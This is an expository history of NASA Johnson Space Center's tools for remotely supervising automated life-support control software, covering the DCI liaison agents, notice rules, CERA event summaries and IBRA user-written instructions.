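The engineers had little money for remote monitoring and managed two small trials, one of emailed notices and one of a log they could read over the web. Schreckenghost and colleagues say that even the simple tools they built were popular, and that users soon asked for more than the developers could provide.

The notices concerned a different kind of sloughing, in the biological processor's eight coiled tubes. *Membrane Bioreactor for the Treatment of Simulated Wastewater* gives their inner diameter as an eighth of an inch and lists heavy maintenance among the design's problems. As the microbial growth inside thickened, the staff had to blow extra air through each tube to clear it. They came in at night and at weekends to do this, and tubes clogged when they forgot or were late.

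About halfway through the test, the control engineers automated the clearing, or sloughing, of the tubes. Once an hour, a scheduling program chose which tube to clear next, based on how each tube's pressure compared with its limit and how long ago it had last been cleared. The water team wanted to watch the new procedure, so the engineers had the sequencer report each slough, with the relevant readings, on the displays, in the log, and by email to subscribers.

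These emails told people about a routine operation they had asked to follow. A failed sequencer, which could wreck a set of membranes, still produced no email. By the end of the test, the software was sloughing one tube an hour, day and night, so anyone subscribed to every notice would have received 24 a day, more than some people would have wanted.

The other trial came near the end of the test. In the laboratory, the engineers regularly used the sequencer's log of the procedures it carried out to find the causes of faults. For two weeks, they had the sequencer send this information to a database they could open over the web, so someone at home could see what the software had been doing as well as what the pumps and tanks were doing.

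Bonasso and colleagues concluded that the web version made it possible to investigate faults remotely, as the engineers already did in the laboratory. The two-week trial showed that the log could reach people outside the laboratory, but no important anomaly occurred, so nobody had to use it to explain a serious fault that had happened while they were away. If the network fault occurred at random about every six weeks, a two-week trial had a roughly 70 percent chance of missing it. The trial would have had to last about 18 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

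## Deciding who is told, how soon and by what channel, 2002 to 2004

The emailed notices in the water test covered only routine tube clearing. If the engineers had added sequencer failures to the same mailing list, by the end of the test, subscribers would have received about a thousand routine emails for each one that required someone to go to the laboratory.

The Distributed Collaboration and Interaction system (DCI) filters events separately for each person. In 2002, Schreckenghost and colleagues set out the principle that a person's role should determine whether they hear about an event, and that the event's importance and urgency and the person's availability should determine how they hear about it.

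The developers ran an early version with the water system in April 2002, the last month of the test. *Demonstration* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2003) reports that they then worked with a simulation of the control software. In January 2004 the engineers began using DCI with the real post-processing system.

### Why the designers did not just add alarms

The designers moved the search for events that interest people into a separate program with its own computing resources. Making the control software send pages would have been a simple next step, since the 1997 software already sounded alarms in the control room. *An Environment for Distributed Collaboration Among Humans and Software Agents* (Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 2003) gives the main reason they did not do this. Control software has limited computing resources and time-critical work to do, and the designers did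 not want to burden it with tasks unrelated to running the plant.

Sending a useful page takes information that control software doesn't otherwise need. The software needs the pump's speed and the tank levels to run a pump, but to tell the right person that the pump has failed, it would also have to track who is on duty this week, whether that person is at a computer, and whether they have agreed to deal with the problem.

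In *Aiding Collaboration Among Humans and Complex Software Agents*, Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues argue that neither sophisticated user interfaces nor "thin wrappers", small programs that put a new interface around existing software, are enough. Something has to keep watch actively, they argue, using knowledge of both the control software and the person. Otherwise the automation becomes one more system for people to monitor, which they wanted to avoid. They thought this could be prevented either by designing the control software for supervision from the start or by putting another program between it and the supervisor. Since 3T was designed for robots and was already running the plant, the second option was more practical.

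The extra layer had drawbacks. The 2003 prototype ran about 30 processes on several computers, and a warning had to pass through several of these processes before anyone saw it. In the first version used with real hardware, a failure of the server that supplied data from the control software could also crash other parts of DCI, until the developers fixed the connection. The control software itself still had to be changed, because an engineer could not use an outside program to adjust its autonomy unless that software supported it.

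A separate program can keep working after the control software has stopped, an advantage the designers did not stress. The 2001 sequencer, for example, could not have sent an email reporting its own crash.

### One liaison agent for each person

DCI gives each member of the team a liaison agent, a program that handles communication between that person and the rest of the system. The developers called it Ariel, after the spirit in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, and made the name stand for Attentive Remote Interaction and Execution Liaison. In *Helping Humans*, Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues describe the parts that worked in the prototype:

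- The state management service keeps a record of the user's role, location, schedule and current activity.
- The location service works out where the user is and whether they are online.
- The notification service decides whether to pass on an event and how prominently to present it.
- The task status service tracks whether the user has accepted, started and finished assigned tasks.
- The user interface service puts notices on the screen and sends emails and pages.

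The idea of a personal agent came partly from the University of Southern California. In *Electric Elves*, Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues (2002) describe a system that had run around the clock at their research institute since June 2000, connected to workstations, fax machines and mobile devices. Each person had an assistant, called Friday, that tracked their location and kept colleagues informed. If someone was going to be late for a meeting, the assistant could reschedule it. The assistants also arranged speakers, rooms and lunches.

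DCI kept the Electric Elves' personal assistant, location tracking and messages to colleagues. The Elves helped people coordinate with one another, but the engineers in Houston also needed to deal with a control program that ran tasks of its own. Schreckenghost and colleagues point out that the Elves had nothing to mediate between a person and software of that kind.

### From an event to a message

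Suppose communication within the post-processing system's control software breaks down at 2:10 a.m. This loss-of-communication anomaly suspends the software until a person resets it.

A program called the Event Detection Assistant monitors the plant's data and the control software's warnings for patterns that the engineers have defined, such as a reading beyond a limit. It can also pass on only the warnings designated as critical. A companion program recognises longer sequences of events and summarises them.

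When the Event Detection Assistant finds a match, it broadcasts a message to all the liaison agents. It needs no information about who is on duty, because each agent decides what to do for its own user. Schreckenghost and colleagues list ten fields in the message. The example contents below are invented.

| Field | Invented content |
|---|---|
| ID | 20417 |
| Timestamp | 02:10 |
| Category | Life support event: communications |
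| Subject | Control communication lost |
| Urgency | High |
| Importance | High |
| Body | The control software has stopped and needs a manual reset. |
| Sender | Event Detection Assistant |
| Receivers | All liaison agents |
| Response time | 60 minutes |

Importance is how critical the information is, and urgency is how quickly the user should hear it. The two can differ. News that a resin bed is slowly losing effectiveness may be important but can wait until morning. A warning that DCI is about to restart is urgent for anyone using it but useless an hour later.

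The body always contains text. It can also include the name of the physical system concerned, the type of warning, a change in a colleague's location or role, or a situation summary, which is a stored account of related events that the user can open later.

### How a notice specification works

Each liaison agent compares the message with a set of rules called notice specifications. A specification has a condition, which determines whether the event reaches the user, and a directive, which determines how.

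The condition consists of one or more tests joined by "and" or "or". Each test has three parts: a property of the message, a matching function and a value. For example, a test might check whether the message's urgency is at least "high". The functions can compare text, whole numbers, positions on an ordered scale, or places in a hierarchy of concepts.

The hierarchy greatly reduces the number of rules needed. In one published example, the category "communications" is a type of life support event, which is a type of event in the physical plant. A specification for all life support events therefore also matches communications events, including any kinds that the engineers later add under that heading. Conditions can also refer to attributes of the user, such as role or location.

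If the condition matches, the directive sets three things:

- **Latency** is how long the notice may wait. *Immediate* means without delay, *deferred* means when the user is available, and *archive* means that the user can look it up at any time.
- **Focus of attention** is how strongly to interrupt. *Primary* draws the user's attention to the notice, *secondary* makes the user aware of it without distracting them, and *no shift* leaves it in the background.
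- **Channel** is the means of delivery. The notice can appear on the screen, wait in a queue until the user logs in, or go out by email or pager. A directive can name several channels, and can name different ones for users who are online and offline.

The software uses the message's urgency field to set the latency and the focus. Keeping these separate allows a notice to arrive at once without being intrusive. DCI has a small toolbar that stays on screen while the user does other work. For a less pressing notice, an icon on the toolbar only changes. For an urgent repair task in the prototype, the icon flashed and the computer made a sound.

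Several specifications often match the same event. In that case the notification service takes the most salient latency and the most salient focus from any of them, and combines all their channels. If latency runs upward from archive through deferred to immediate, and focus from no shift through secondary to primary, then for *n* matching specifications:

- latency = max(L₁, …, Lₙ)
- focus = max(F₁, …, Fₙ)
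- channels = C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

Under this rule, adding a specification can make a notice more prominent but never less. The result can also differ from every individual specification. If one is "immediate, no shift" and another is "archive, primary", the user gets an immediate notice that demands attention.

An event that matches no specification doesn't reach the user. Since each agent filters for itself, a badly written condition could keep an event from the whole team even if every agent worked correctly.

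### A worked example

This invented example follows the published rules. The engineer on duty is at home and not logged in to DCI when the message about the lost communication arrives, and two specifications match.

| Specification | Latency | Focus | Channels if online | Channels if offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: any life support event | Deferred | Secondary | Screen | Queue, email |
| B: communications event with high urgency | Immediate | Primary | Screen | Queue, pager |
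| Combined result | Immediate | Primary | Screen | Queue, email, pager |

The engineer is offline, so the agent sends a page and an email and puts the notice in the queue. When the engineer logs in, the notice appears in a chronological list with its time, its subject and a "P" to show that the agent sent a page. Selecting the notice opens the full message.

Under specification A alone, the system would only send an email and leave the notice in the queue, and the engineer would probably see neither before morning. Specification A is sensible for routine events, but here it would repeat the overnight gap of the earlier water test.

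### Roles, logins and presence

Besides the Prime, the control team had a Backup and a Coordinator. The Backup, also replaced weekly, took over if the Prime could not respond. The permanent Coordinator, who knew the control software best, oversaw both engineers' work and served as a second backup.

Specifications belong to roles, and only one person holds each role at a time. When an engineer becomes Prime, their liaison agent loads the Prime's specifications, so nobody has to rewrite any rules. In the prototype, the Prime received a page or a prominent on-screen notice about an important anomaly, while the Backup's agent logged the same event without disturbing her.

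Schreckenghost and colleagues contrast this with commercial paging software of the time, which used fixed routing specified in advance. DCI could change both the recipient and the channel as circumstances changed, but its routing was only as accurate as the roles recorded in the system. At the weekly changeover the Coordinator usually had to start a new plan by hand. If he forgot, the pages would presumably have gone to the previous week's engineer.

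The agent's choice of channel also depends on whether its user is online, which in DCI means logged in to the agent. When a user logged in from a desktop computer, the prototype could also determine their location by matching the computer's network address to an office or laboratory. The developers added satellite positioning for use outdoors. Indoors, where the signal didn't reach, the agent used the last known position and made it less precise as time passed, from "office" to "NASA JSC" (Johnson Space Center) and then to "Houston".

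The version in use in 2004 was simpler. It relied on logins alone and described a user's presence as online, local or remote. Schreckenghost and colleagues found these terms easy for both the engineers and the other services to use.

Being logged in is weak evidence that a user is looking at the screen. The prototype counted users as online while they had an active session, so an engineer who went home without logging out still counted as online until the session timed out. An urgent notice arriving in that period would have flashed on an unattended monitor, and under specification B above the system would not have paged the engineer.

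Wrongly marking an engineer offline does much less harm than wrongly marking one online, since it results in an unnecessary page. One of the 2004 changes made the worse mistake less likely. Engineers could log in from several places, and when they logged out of the latest one, the system showed them as logged in at the previous one. The developers changed the software so that logging out anywhere ended every session.

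### Organizational rules and personal preferences

The specifications encode the communication protocols that NASA uses in mission training. Schreckenghost and colleagues therefore argue that the organization managing the team, which for astronauts would be the Crew Office, should write and maintain the specifications. Individuals can add preferences about how they receive notices, but these preferences may not weaken or override the organization's rules.

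If a preference counts as one more matching specification, the combination rule alone ensures that an engineer who prefers email can get an email as well as the required page, but not instead of it.

It makes sense to give the organization the final say, because a Prime who silences the pager for a night gets all the benefit of the quiet, while most of the harm falls on the plant and the rest of the team if something breaks. The team has also planned its week assuming the Prime will hear about serious faults. If each engineer could silence those alerts privately, the roster would no longer show who was reachable.

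One drawback of this policy is that an engineer can't fix a rule that produces too many alerts. Shuttle controllers had already shown that people under pressure stop paying attention to software that interrupts them unhelpfully. An engineer who can't stop useless pages in the software can still leave the pager in a drawer, and the organization won't know. The policy therefore depends on someone revising the shared rules when users complain.

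### Interrupting too often or telling too late

Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted people to read notices when they chose, unless a notice was urgent or important enough to need their attention at once. They also wanted the urgency to rise if the situation got worse. A notice about a routine tube clearing could wait in the archive, while a notice about lost communication would wake the Prime but not the Backup.

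Somebody has to decide in advance which events belong in which group, and the decision is difficult. A serious event classed as routine may wait in the queue all night, whereas with the opposite mistake one engineer loses some sleep, so paging is safer for any single event. But a team that pages engineers about every doubtful event will send so many pages that the engineers stop trusting them.

If an event that seemed minor leads to a more urgent one, the Event Detection Assistant can broadcast a new message, and each agent will apply its rules again. This can partly correct an early misjudgment, but only if the engineers have also defined the later event.

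Two planned services would have made the system more flexible. The interruption handling service would have helped determine when and how intrusively to interrupt users, and then helped them return to their tasks. The interactive event service would have let engineers set up temporary alerts during unusual operations, for example on a pump they had just repaired. Schreckenghost and colleagues intended these alerts to go only to the people dealing with the situation. Neither service worked in the prototype, so whether it interrupted a user depended mainly on the event's urgency and the user's role and presence. An engineer would get much the same flashing icon during a difficult repair as while reading email.

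### What happens if the Prime does not respond

Sending a page doesn't confirm that anyone has read it, so DCI also treats each serious anomaly as a repair task that a particular person must accept. An activity planner, separate from the one in the control software, adds the task to the Prime's schedule, and the Prime's agent requests an acknowledgement.

The designers limited these requests because people don't follow plans the way software does. Martin and colleagues explain that the control software acknowledges every instruction and carries it out as soon as possible, while a person who accepts a plan intends to complete it but commits less firmly to how and when. People also start tasks without saying so, forget to report finishing them, and find frequent questions a burden.

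For meetings and other routine work, the agent therefore asks for nothing and infers progress from the available evidence. Martin and colleagues rank this evidence by strength:

1. The effects of the work appear in the plant's data.
2. The user carries out the task through a computer that DCI can monitor.
3. The user moves to the place where the task should happen.
4. The scheduled time arrives, and the user has previously viewed the task in the schedule.

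The weakest evidence may be enough for a meeting, but a critical task needs stronger evidence. If the Prime doesn't acknowledge a repair task within a set time, the agent marks it as failed, and the planner assigns it to the Backup. DCI notifies both engineers, because a Prime who sees the original page late might otherwise drive to the laboratory and start work that the Backup is already doing.

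The developers demonstrated the whole sequence with a loss-of-communication anomaly. The Prime was offline and did not answer the page, so his agent repeated the request with greater urgency. When he still did not respond, the planner reassigned the task to the Backup. She was online and acknowledged the schedule change on screen, then travelled to the laboratory, where she read a summary of the anomaly before deciding what to do. Her agent notified her when the water system had returned to normal. The Prime later logged in and read how the team had handled the problem. The Coordinator received updates from his own agent throughout.

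This showed that the services could work together. It was weaker evidence of how quickly real engineers would respond, because the developers had chosen the scenario in advance and the prototype simulated both the water system and the pager server.

If the first request goes unanswered for *a* minutes and the reminder for *b* minutes, and the Backup then accepts at once and takes *r* minutes to reach the laboratory, help arrives *a* + *b* + *r* minutes after the first request. With invented figures of 15, 15 and 60 minutes, that is an hour and a half, well within the five hours that the microbes in the earlier plant could survive without feed water. When the Prime relied on checking the displays every few hours, the fault might still have gone unnoticed by then.

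Shorter limits would bring in the Backup sooner but would also take tasks from Primes who were willing to do them. An engineer paged in a car or a meeting may be able to respond but unable to get online to accept the task. In 2004 the developers were working on a way to accept or decline by pager. They were also considering giving each repair to whoever was available when the anomaly occurred, which would avoid waiting for a Prime who could not come.

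## Reconstructing what happened from event summaries, 2003 to 2005

An engineer who accepts a repair task still has to find out what went wrong, but the plant's current readings may no longer show it. In the earlier example of the stopped reverse osmosis pump, the pressure that might have explained the shutdown had fallen by the time the engineer looked.

*Complex Event Pattern Recognition for Long-Term System Monitoring* (Fitzgerald, Firby and colleagues, 2004) attributes part of this problem to operator displays, which usually show little more than the system's present state. The standard alternative is to log everything, but over long periods the logs become too large and detailed to analyse. The water recovery system had about 200 sensors and actuators. A typical row in its reverse osmosis log had a date, a time and a string of numbers such as 15121, 12470 and 247. To trace a stoppage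 in such a log, an engineer had to know which columns to compare and roughly when to look.

DCI used two programs to turn readings into events that an engineer could recognise.

### Testing conditions and matching patterns

The Event Detection Assistant checks readings and warnings against simple conditions. It can report low pressure and a stopped pump, but not whether the two belong to the same shutdown.

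The Complex Event Recognition Architecture (CERA), from the software company I/NET, groups such events together. Schreckenghost and colleagues explain that it uses techniques developed for parsing human language. CERA combines readings into simple events and simple events into a named situation, such as a startup, much as a parser combines words into phrases and phrases into a sentence.

An expert on the plant writes an event definition for each situation. The definition contains a pattern to look for and an action to take when the pattern is complete. The action usually announces a new event, which can then serve as one element of a larger pattern. The main types of pattern are:

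- **All:** every listed event occurs, in any order.
- **One of:** any one of the listed events occurs.
- **In order:** the listed events occur in sequence, though unrelated events may come between them.
- **Within:** an event takes less than a given time from start to finish.
- **Without:** an event falls entirely outside a given period.

CERA can also use the relations between time intervals that the computer scientist James Allen defined in 1983. If event A runs from a₁ to a₂ and event B from b₁ to b₂, the relations are as follows, with invented examples.

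| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | a₂ < b₁ | A membrane cleaning ends an hour before a shutdown begins |
| A meets B | a₂ = b₁ | One treatment cycle ends as the next begins |
| A overlaps B | a₁ < b₁ < a₂ < b₂ | A pressure drop continues into a longer pump stoppage |
| A starts B | a₁ = b₁ and a₂ < b₂ | A heater's warm-up begins with an evaporation run |
| A during B | b₁ < a₁ and a₂ < b₂ | A sensor reads high in the middle of its calibration |
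| A finishes B | b₁ < a₁ and a₂ = b₂ | A warning begins partway through an outage and ends with it |
| A equals B | a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂ | The lamps are on for exactly as long as water flows |

Swapping A and B in the first six gives six more relations, for a total of 13. With these relations, a definition can treat a high oxygen reading during a calibration differently from the same reading at any other time. The relations that need two times to be equal are harder to use with real data, because two events four minutes apart may appear to coincide in a log with a row every five minutes.

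### A loss of communication, replayed from the logs

Fitzgerald and colleagues tried CERA on logs from the water recovery test, replaying them as if the events were happening live. One definition covered a loss of communication between the sequencer and the hardware. It required a loss of contact followed by all four stages entering safe mode, in any order. A larger definition then required all four to restart. The replay produced this sequence:

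| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:56 | Contact is lost |
| 04:02 | CERA recognises the loss |
| 04:04 | Reverse osmosis and air evaporation enter safe mode |
| 04:05 | The biological processor enters safe mode |
| 04:09 | Post-processing enters safe mode, and CERA reports the loss and the four shutdowns as one situation |
| 14:32 | Contact returns, and air evaporation restarts |
| 14:48 | Reverse osmosis restarts, but air evaporation stops again |
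| 14:50 | Post-processing restarts |
| 14:52 | Air evaporation restarts, and CERA reports the whole episode as running from 03:56 to 14:52 |

CERA could place the loss at 03:56 because the logged message gave the number of seconds since the last contact. The six-minute delay is consistent with the watchdog timers described earlier, which acted after five minutes without contact.

By 14:50 each stage had restarted at least once, so a program that only checked for restarts would have reported the plant running while air evaporation was down. CERA avoided this mistake because a definition can specify that a later event cancels an earlier one, which Fitzgerald and colleagues call contravention. When air evaporation stopped at 14:48, its 14:32 restart no longer counted.

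A pattern can also be useful before it is complete. If two stages have entered safe mode after a loss of contact, an engineer can expect the other two to follow. If they haven't after an hour, the engineer has a specific reason to worry about them.

CERA replayed two days of data, or 2,346 events, in 3.55 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time. Four stages with a log row every five minutes would produce 2,304 rows in two days, so nearly all of those events must have been five-minute readings. The trial therefore didn't show how well CERA would find short events, such as the four-minute membrane cleanings that the same logs often missed.

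The sequence is much easier to read than the rows of numbers behind it, but it doesn't explain why contact took more than ten and a half hours to return. It doesn't record who noticed the problem, what they tried or what they suspected. In a Shuttle handover, the incoming controller would have asked about those things.

### How the startup definition works

Schreckenghost and colleagues print the definition that CERA used to recognise a startup of the post-processing system. It is an in-order pattern with three elements:

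1. The change to flowing air and water has started.
2. The first ultraviolet lamp is on.
3. The flow of air into the system is increasing.

Each element is defined separately. For example, CERA checks the relay that switches the lamp. If the relay's value is above zero, CERA signals that the lamp is on. Otherwise, it signals that the lamp is not on. When all three elements have occurred in order, CERA stores the startup as "PPS Startup", with its start and end times, and announces that the startup is complete.

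The definition combines actions by the control software, such as switching on a lamp, with evidence that the plant responded, such as rising air flow.

The pattern checks only one of the system's three lamps, so CERA would report a complete startup even if the other two had failed. The pattern also has no time limit, so a startup that took an hour longer than usual would still match, and an engineer would have to notice the delay from the recorded times. Despite these gaps, the control engineers used the summaries to check that routine changes like this happened correctly and on time.

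### The safing of 17 November 2004

DCI's Situation Viewer displays a stored situation as a tree. The top level gives a short account of what happened, and the reader can open each event to see the evidence for it. *Situation views* describes this as providing quick overviews with details on demand. Thronesbery and Schreckenghost also made the display show how the software defined each event and what values to expect, which would help an engineer who hadn't looked at the plant for days.

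On the afternoon of 17 November 2004, the post-processing system went into its safe state. Fully opened, the tree for this event looked roughly like this:

- Halt air and water flow, 15:07
  - Oxygen concentrator feed pump relay on, 15:07
  - Oxygen concentrator feed pump relay off, 15:07
- Confirm ultraviolet lamps off, 15:08
  - Relays for lamps 1, 2 and 3 all at 0, 15:08
- One of:
  - Decreasing input air flow (in grey)
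  - Decreasing input water pressure, 15:08
    - Input pressure below 1.4, 15:08

An engineer with little time could stop at the top level, which shows that the flow halted, the lamps went off and the pressure then dropped. The lower levels show the evidence for those statements. "Halt air and water flow" means that a pump's relay switched from on to off, and "lamps off" means that three relays read zero. These relay states don't directly measure flow or light, but the pressure reading shows that the plant itself had responded.

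At the bottom of the tree, the engineer can open the readings that triggered each event, along with other readings from the same period. The viewer shows them as a plot, a table, or a set of minimum, maximum and average values.

Black text marks events that CERA observed, and grey text marks those it did not. Schreckenghost and colleagues include the grey events to remind the engineer of the other ways a safing can unfold and to make similar episodes easier to compare. If the pressure had dropped first in five previous safings and the air flow dropped first in the sixth, the engineer could see the difference without searching the raw data.

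An event shown in grey may still have happened. Here, the air flow also fell below its limit, about seven minutes after the pressure did. The pattern needed only one of the two, so it was already complete when the air flow dropped. An engineer who read the grey line as "air flow stayed normal" would discover the mistake only by opening the plot.

Both views of the tree printed in the paper show the pressure drop at 15:08. In NASA's scanned copy, a sentence about the plot gives the time as 15:OO, with two letter Os for the minutes, so the scanner probably misread an 8. A time of 15:08 also fits the order of events in the tree, where the pressure dropped after the pump stopped.

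If 15:00 were correct, the pressure would have dropped seven minutes before the pump stopped and might have caused it to stop. The tree could still show 15:08, because an in-order pattern skips low pressure readings until it has matched the earlier elements, then records the time of the next low reading. An engineer looking for the cause of a shutdown should therefore check the plot to see when the pressure crossed the limit.

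The definition of safing also seems to have changed. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a version in which the post-processing system counted as safe only when the pressure was below 1.4, the air flow was below 200 and a third value was zero. In the later version, either low pressure or low air flow is enough. Under the earlier rule, CERA would have recognised the November safing about seven minutes later. Neither paper discusses the difference, but it matters when comparing safing times from different months.

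### The list of notices and the archive

Engineers could also follow events through the Notice Viewer, which listed everything a person's liaison agent had passed on, in order of arrival. One tab showed all the notices, and separate tabs showed those about the plant, those about colleagues' roles and locations, and those from the agent itself. Some notices had a button that opened the related situation as a tree.

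The list is often enough to explain an ordinary night. In one published example, DCI restarted and a water test began at about six on a Monday evening. The system shut down at 5:41 the next morning because its feed tank was empty, and started again at 7:04. An engineer who logged in at eight could see from a few lines that the system had been idle for 83 minutes and that nothing had broken.

The order in which notices arrive can be misleading for longer episodes, because CERA can report a complete situation only after it ends. A notice covering the whole communication loss would have arrived at 14:52, almost eleven hours after the trouble began. The body of each notice therefore also gives the time of the event.

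Because each agent filters notices by role, an engineer who becomes Prime on Monday may not have received everything the previous Prime saw. The archive can supply what the engineer missed. Schreckenghost and colleagues had DCI record every event its programs exchanged, in a new file each day, and back up the files to tape. Engineers also needed the archive for older notices, because the developers limited how many notices an agent could hold to stop the program from growing during long runs.

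Engineers open these records in a tool called the Event Logger, where they can search by period, category or words in the subject line. They can also exclude matches, which is a quick way to hide routine notices and see the few that remain. Searching works best if the people who write event definitions use consistent names, because a search for "safing" will miss a notice titled "system safe".

### Slow changes

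Gradual wear, which the water team had struggled to see from one day to the next, has no single moment that an event definition could capture. Schreckenghost and colleagues therefore used CERA to produce a daily performance summary for the post-processing system. It contained:

- the percentage change in how heavily the ion exchange beds were loaded with the substances they remove
- the average power that the system used
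- the lowest and highest levels of organic carbon in the water, and the periods when the level was high

An engineer can use the rate of change in loading to predict when a bed will be full. If a bed is 70 percent loaded and gains four percentage points a day, it will be full in about seven and a half days, so the engineer can plan its replacement. An alarm set at 95 percent would give little more than a day's warning.

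The periods of high carbon matter because a daily maximum doesn't show whether the level was high for ten minutes or ten hours. The summary might also reveal faults that the event definitions miss. For instance, if the second and third lamps failed at startup, power use should fall and organic carbon might rise.

The software collected these figures but left people to interpret them. Shuttle controllers had long used strip charts to predict when a reading would reach its limit, and they often asked for software that could interpret trends in real time. Schreckenghost and colleagues explain that this is difficult because connected systems affect one another and the meaning of a trend depends heavily on the situation. For example, average power falls when a plant spends half the day in standby.

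The 2004 test did not test the daily summaries very well. The first seven runs of the post-processing system lasted between 8 and 72 hours, and each used a different hardware configuration, such as a new mix of resins in the beds. An engineer could have compared at most three or four daily summaries from one configuration. A gradual decline over several months, the kind an absent supervisor is most likely to miss, could not have appeared in a single run.

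### Events that nobody defined in advance

Like the slough detector in the earlier water test, CERA can recognise only what someone has described to it. If a plant fails in a new way, CERA may recognise a few of the events involved but not the connection between them.

In the replayed logs, the reverse osmosis stage stopped at 00:49, about three hours before the communication loss. Post-processing stopped six minutes later, and both restarted at 01:14. This was probably one disturbance, since reverse osmosis supplies most of the water that post-processing polishes. But the published definitions contain no pattern for it, so the episode appears as eight separate lines, and the reader has to work out that they are related.

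A familiar fault can also fail to match its definition if it develops in an unusual way. The summary of a communication loss required all four stages to enter safe mode. If one failed to do so, the pattern would never finish, and the engineer would get no summary when it was most needed. The pattern might also never finish if a stage was already in safe mode when contact failed. Air evaporation was in safe mode from 02:10 to 02:14 that night. If contact had failed at 02:12, the stage would have had no reason to enter safe mode again, and CERA might have waited indefinitely for it to do so.

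The designers had several partial solutions. In the 2004 version, CERA sent the liaison agents each smaller event as soon as it recognised one, so an engineer could receive notices that three stages had entered safe mode even if the full summary never appeared. The notices arrived in chronological order, which helped, but the engineer still had to connect them.

Engineers could also go back to the raw data, which works for any kind of fault if the software recorded enough of it. Schreckenghost and colleagues saved space by logging readings less often when conditions were quiet. That is reasonable for a plant that spends days in a steady state, but software with no rule for an unfamiliar fault may classify conditions as quiet while the fault develops. The record could then have the fewest readings from the hours before anyone realised something was wrong. The earlier replay had a related weakness,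 because CERA began saving readings for its summary only after it had recognised the loss of contact. An engineer looking for the cause would have needed the ordinary logs from before that point.

The third answer was to change the definitions. During the year-long test, Schreckenghost and colleagues added and modified definitions as the engineers changed what they wanted to see or how they ran the plant, adjustments they describe as minor. They also had to fix errors in the detection software, including bugs in CERA, so a missing summary could mean that the event had not occurred, nobody had defined it, or the program had failed.

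A new definition helps with the next occurrence of a fault, and it could help with past ones if engineers ran it over the archived logs. At the speed of the replay trial, CERA would need about 11 minutes to process a year of five-minute readings from all four stages. An engineer who discovered a new fault in June could then check whether it had also happened, unnoticed, in February. The papers on the test don't mention anyone doing this.

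### Letting engineers write the instructions

The CERA definitions looked like computer code, so an engineer who wanted to track something new would probably have had to wait for a developer's help. Jane Malin's group at Johnson Space Center was working on tools that would let flight controllers write such definitions themselves.

*Agent-Supported Mission Operations Teamwork* (Malin, 2003) describes the Intelligent Briefing and Response Assistant (IBRA), a program that watches a stream of data and follows instructions. Each instruction has a trigger, which is a pattern in the data, and one or more actions, such as collecting more data, writing a log entry, preparing a report or notifying the right people. Users build an instruction in an editor, starting from old data logs or existing instructions and choosing the actions from a menu.

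Malin's example begins with a nitrogen tank that has refilled several times in 24 hours, which makes the controllers suspect a leak. They refill it to about 196 pounds per square inch and watch the pressure fall. One instruction notes the time and pressure at the start, another takes effect when the pressure reaches 190, and a third at 185. The last two also calculate the rate of loss since the previous measurement:

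rate = (previous pressure − current pressure) / time between the measurements

IBRA reports a leak if the rate is too high and no leak if it is normal. A controller who wants a more precise result can copy an existing instruction, change the pressure to 187 and load the new version, without asking a software developer. The results go into the controllers' electronic log, where they remain available for later decisions.

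This makes the list of recognised events much easier to extend, but someone still has to suspect a problem first. In the example, a person had to decide the repeated refills were odd before anyone could write instructions for a leak test. The group demonstrated the leak test in a simulation, which does not show how often busy controllers would write their own instructions during a real mission.

Malin, Arthur Molin and Thronesbery developed the idea further in *Managing and Instructing Information Assistants*, published in *Persistent Assistants*, the proceedings of a 2005 AAAI symposium on artificial intelligence. They built prototype tools for flight controllers and engineers to create, review and supervise such assistants. One tool let users view an existing instruction and create a similar one from it. The group also studied a tool that a control center already used for similar work,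 and designed a new interface based on what they learned.

Instructions need to be reviewed because they accumulate. A controller may set a limit for one unusual week and forget to remove it, and six months later a colleague receives a leak report based on a limit that no longer makes sense. If the colleague can open the instruction and read its trigger, the mistake is easy to find.

Schreckenghost and colleagues connected IBRA to DCI using the same message format as the Event Detection Assistant and CERA, so events that IBRA detected could reach engineers through their liaison agents. Malin's group was also building a shared log where controllers typed their own notes. The log copied selected entries into the handover report for the next shift. An automatic entry about falling pressure could then appear beside a controller's note about the possible cause.

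## Getting up to date and taking back control

An engineer could learn what had happened overnight from a situation summary, but still had to go to the laboratory to reset the control software or repair a pump. Before changing anything there, the engineer had to know whether a colleague was already working on the plant and how the software would react.

### From the first alert to the laboratory

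Schreckenghost and colleagues describe how the Prime got up to date before DCI. The Prime first looked at the schematics and, if something seemed wrong, turned to the tables of logged data. If the tables didn't explain the problem, or if the plant needed a repair, the Prime went to the laboratory, where they could get more information from the control software and adjust the equipment.

The first step was the weak point, because the Prime opened the tables only if the schematics looked wrong. If a fault had already cleared, or had left believable readings, the Prime had no reason to look further. The sequencer's log was the most useful record but also the hardest to reach, because engineers could read it only in the laboratory, except during the two-week web trial.

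With DCI, the Prime started from a notice. After logging in over a secure connection, the Prime could read the notice and, if CERA had recognised the situation, open the summary in the Situation Viewer. The Prime often checked the group view next, which showed each colleague's role, location and schedule. Schreckenghost and colleagues explain that the Coordinator could set off a loss-of-communication alarm by accident while working on the control system. If the group view showed he was in the laboratory, the Prime phoned him and they decided what, if anything, the Prime should do. If the fault was real, the Coordinator usually handled it because he was already there.

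Phoning the plant was the closest these engineers came to a Shuttle handover. In a minute they could learn something the plant's data could not show, such as whether a colleague had caused the alarm. But this worked only when someone was at the plant, which was least likely at night.

Travel to the laboratory took up to half the time needed for some repair tasks. For a two-hour task with an hour of travel, sending a command from home could save the whole hour, while a better summary might save a few minutes of reading. Bonasso and colleagues recall several occasions in the earlier water test when an engineer or the water team's manager would have liked to restart a subsystem from home or a desk, but they did not try it for security reasons.

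### Suspending part of the automation

When the Johnson engineers needed to work safely on the plant, they tried to avoid switching the automation off completely because, as Schreckenghost and colleagues explain, this makes returning to full autonomy more complicated. After a two-hour shutdown, the software would have to work out which valves and pumps had changed while it was off. Monitoring continued during a partial suspension, so the software already had this information when the engineer finished.

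The engineers could therefore suspend as much or as little of the automation as a job required. In the 1997 test, for example, the software had to stop injecting carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while people were inside. In the water test, staff could command a single pump or valve, run a longer procedure such as emptying brine from the reverse osmosis stage, or start and stop automatic control of a whole stage.

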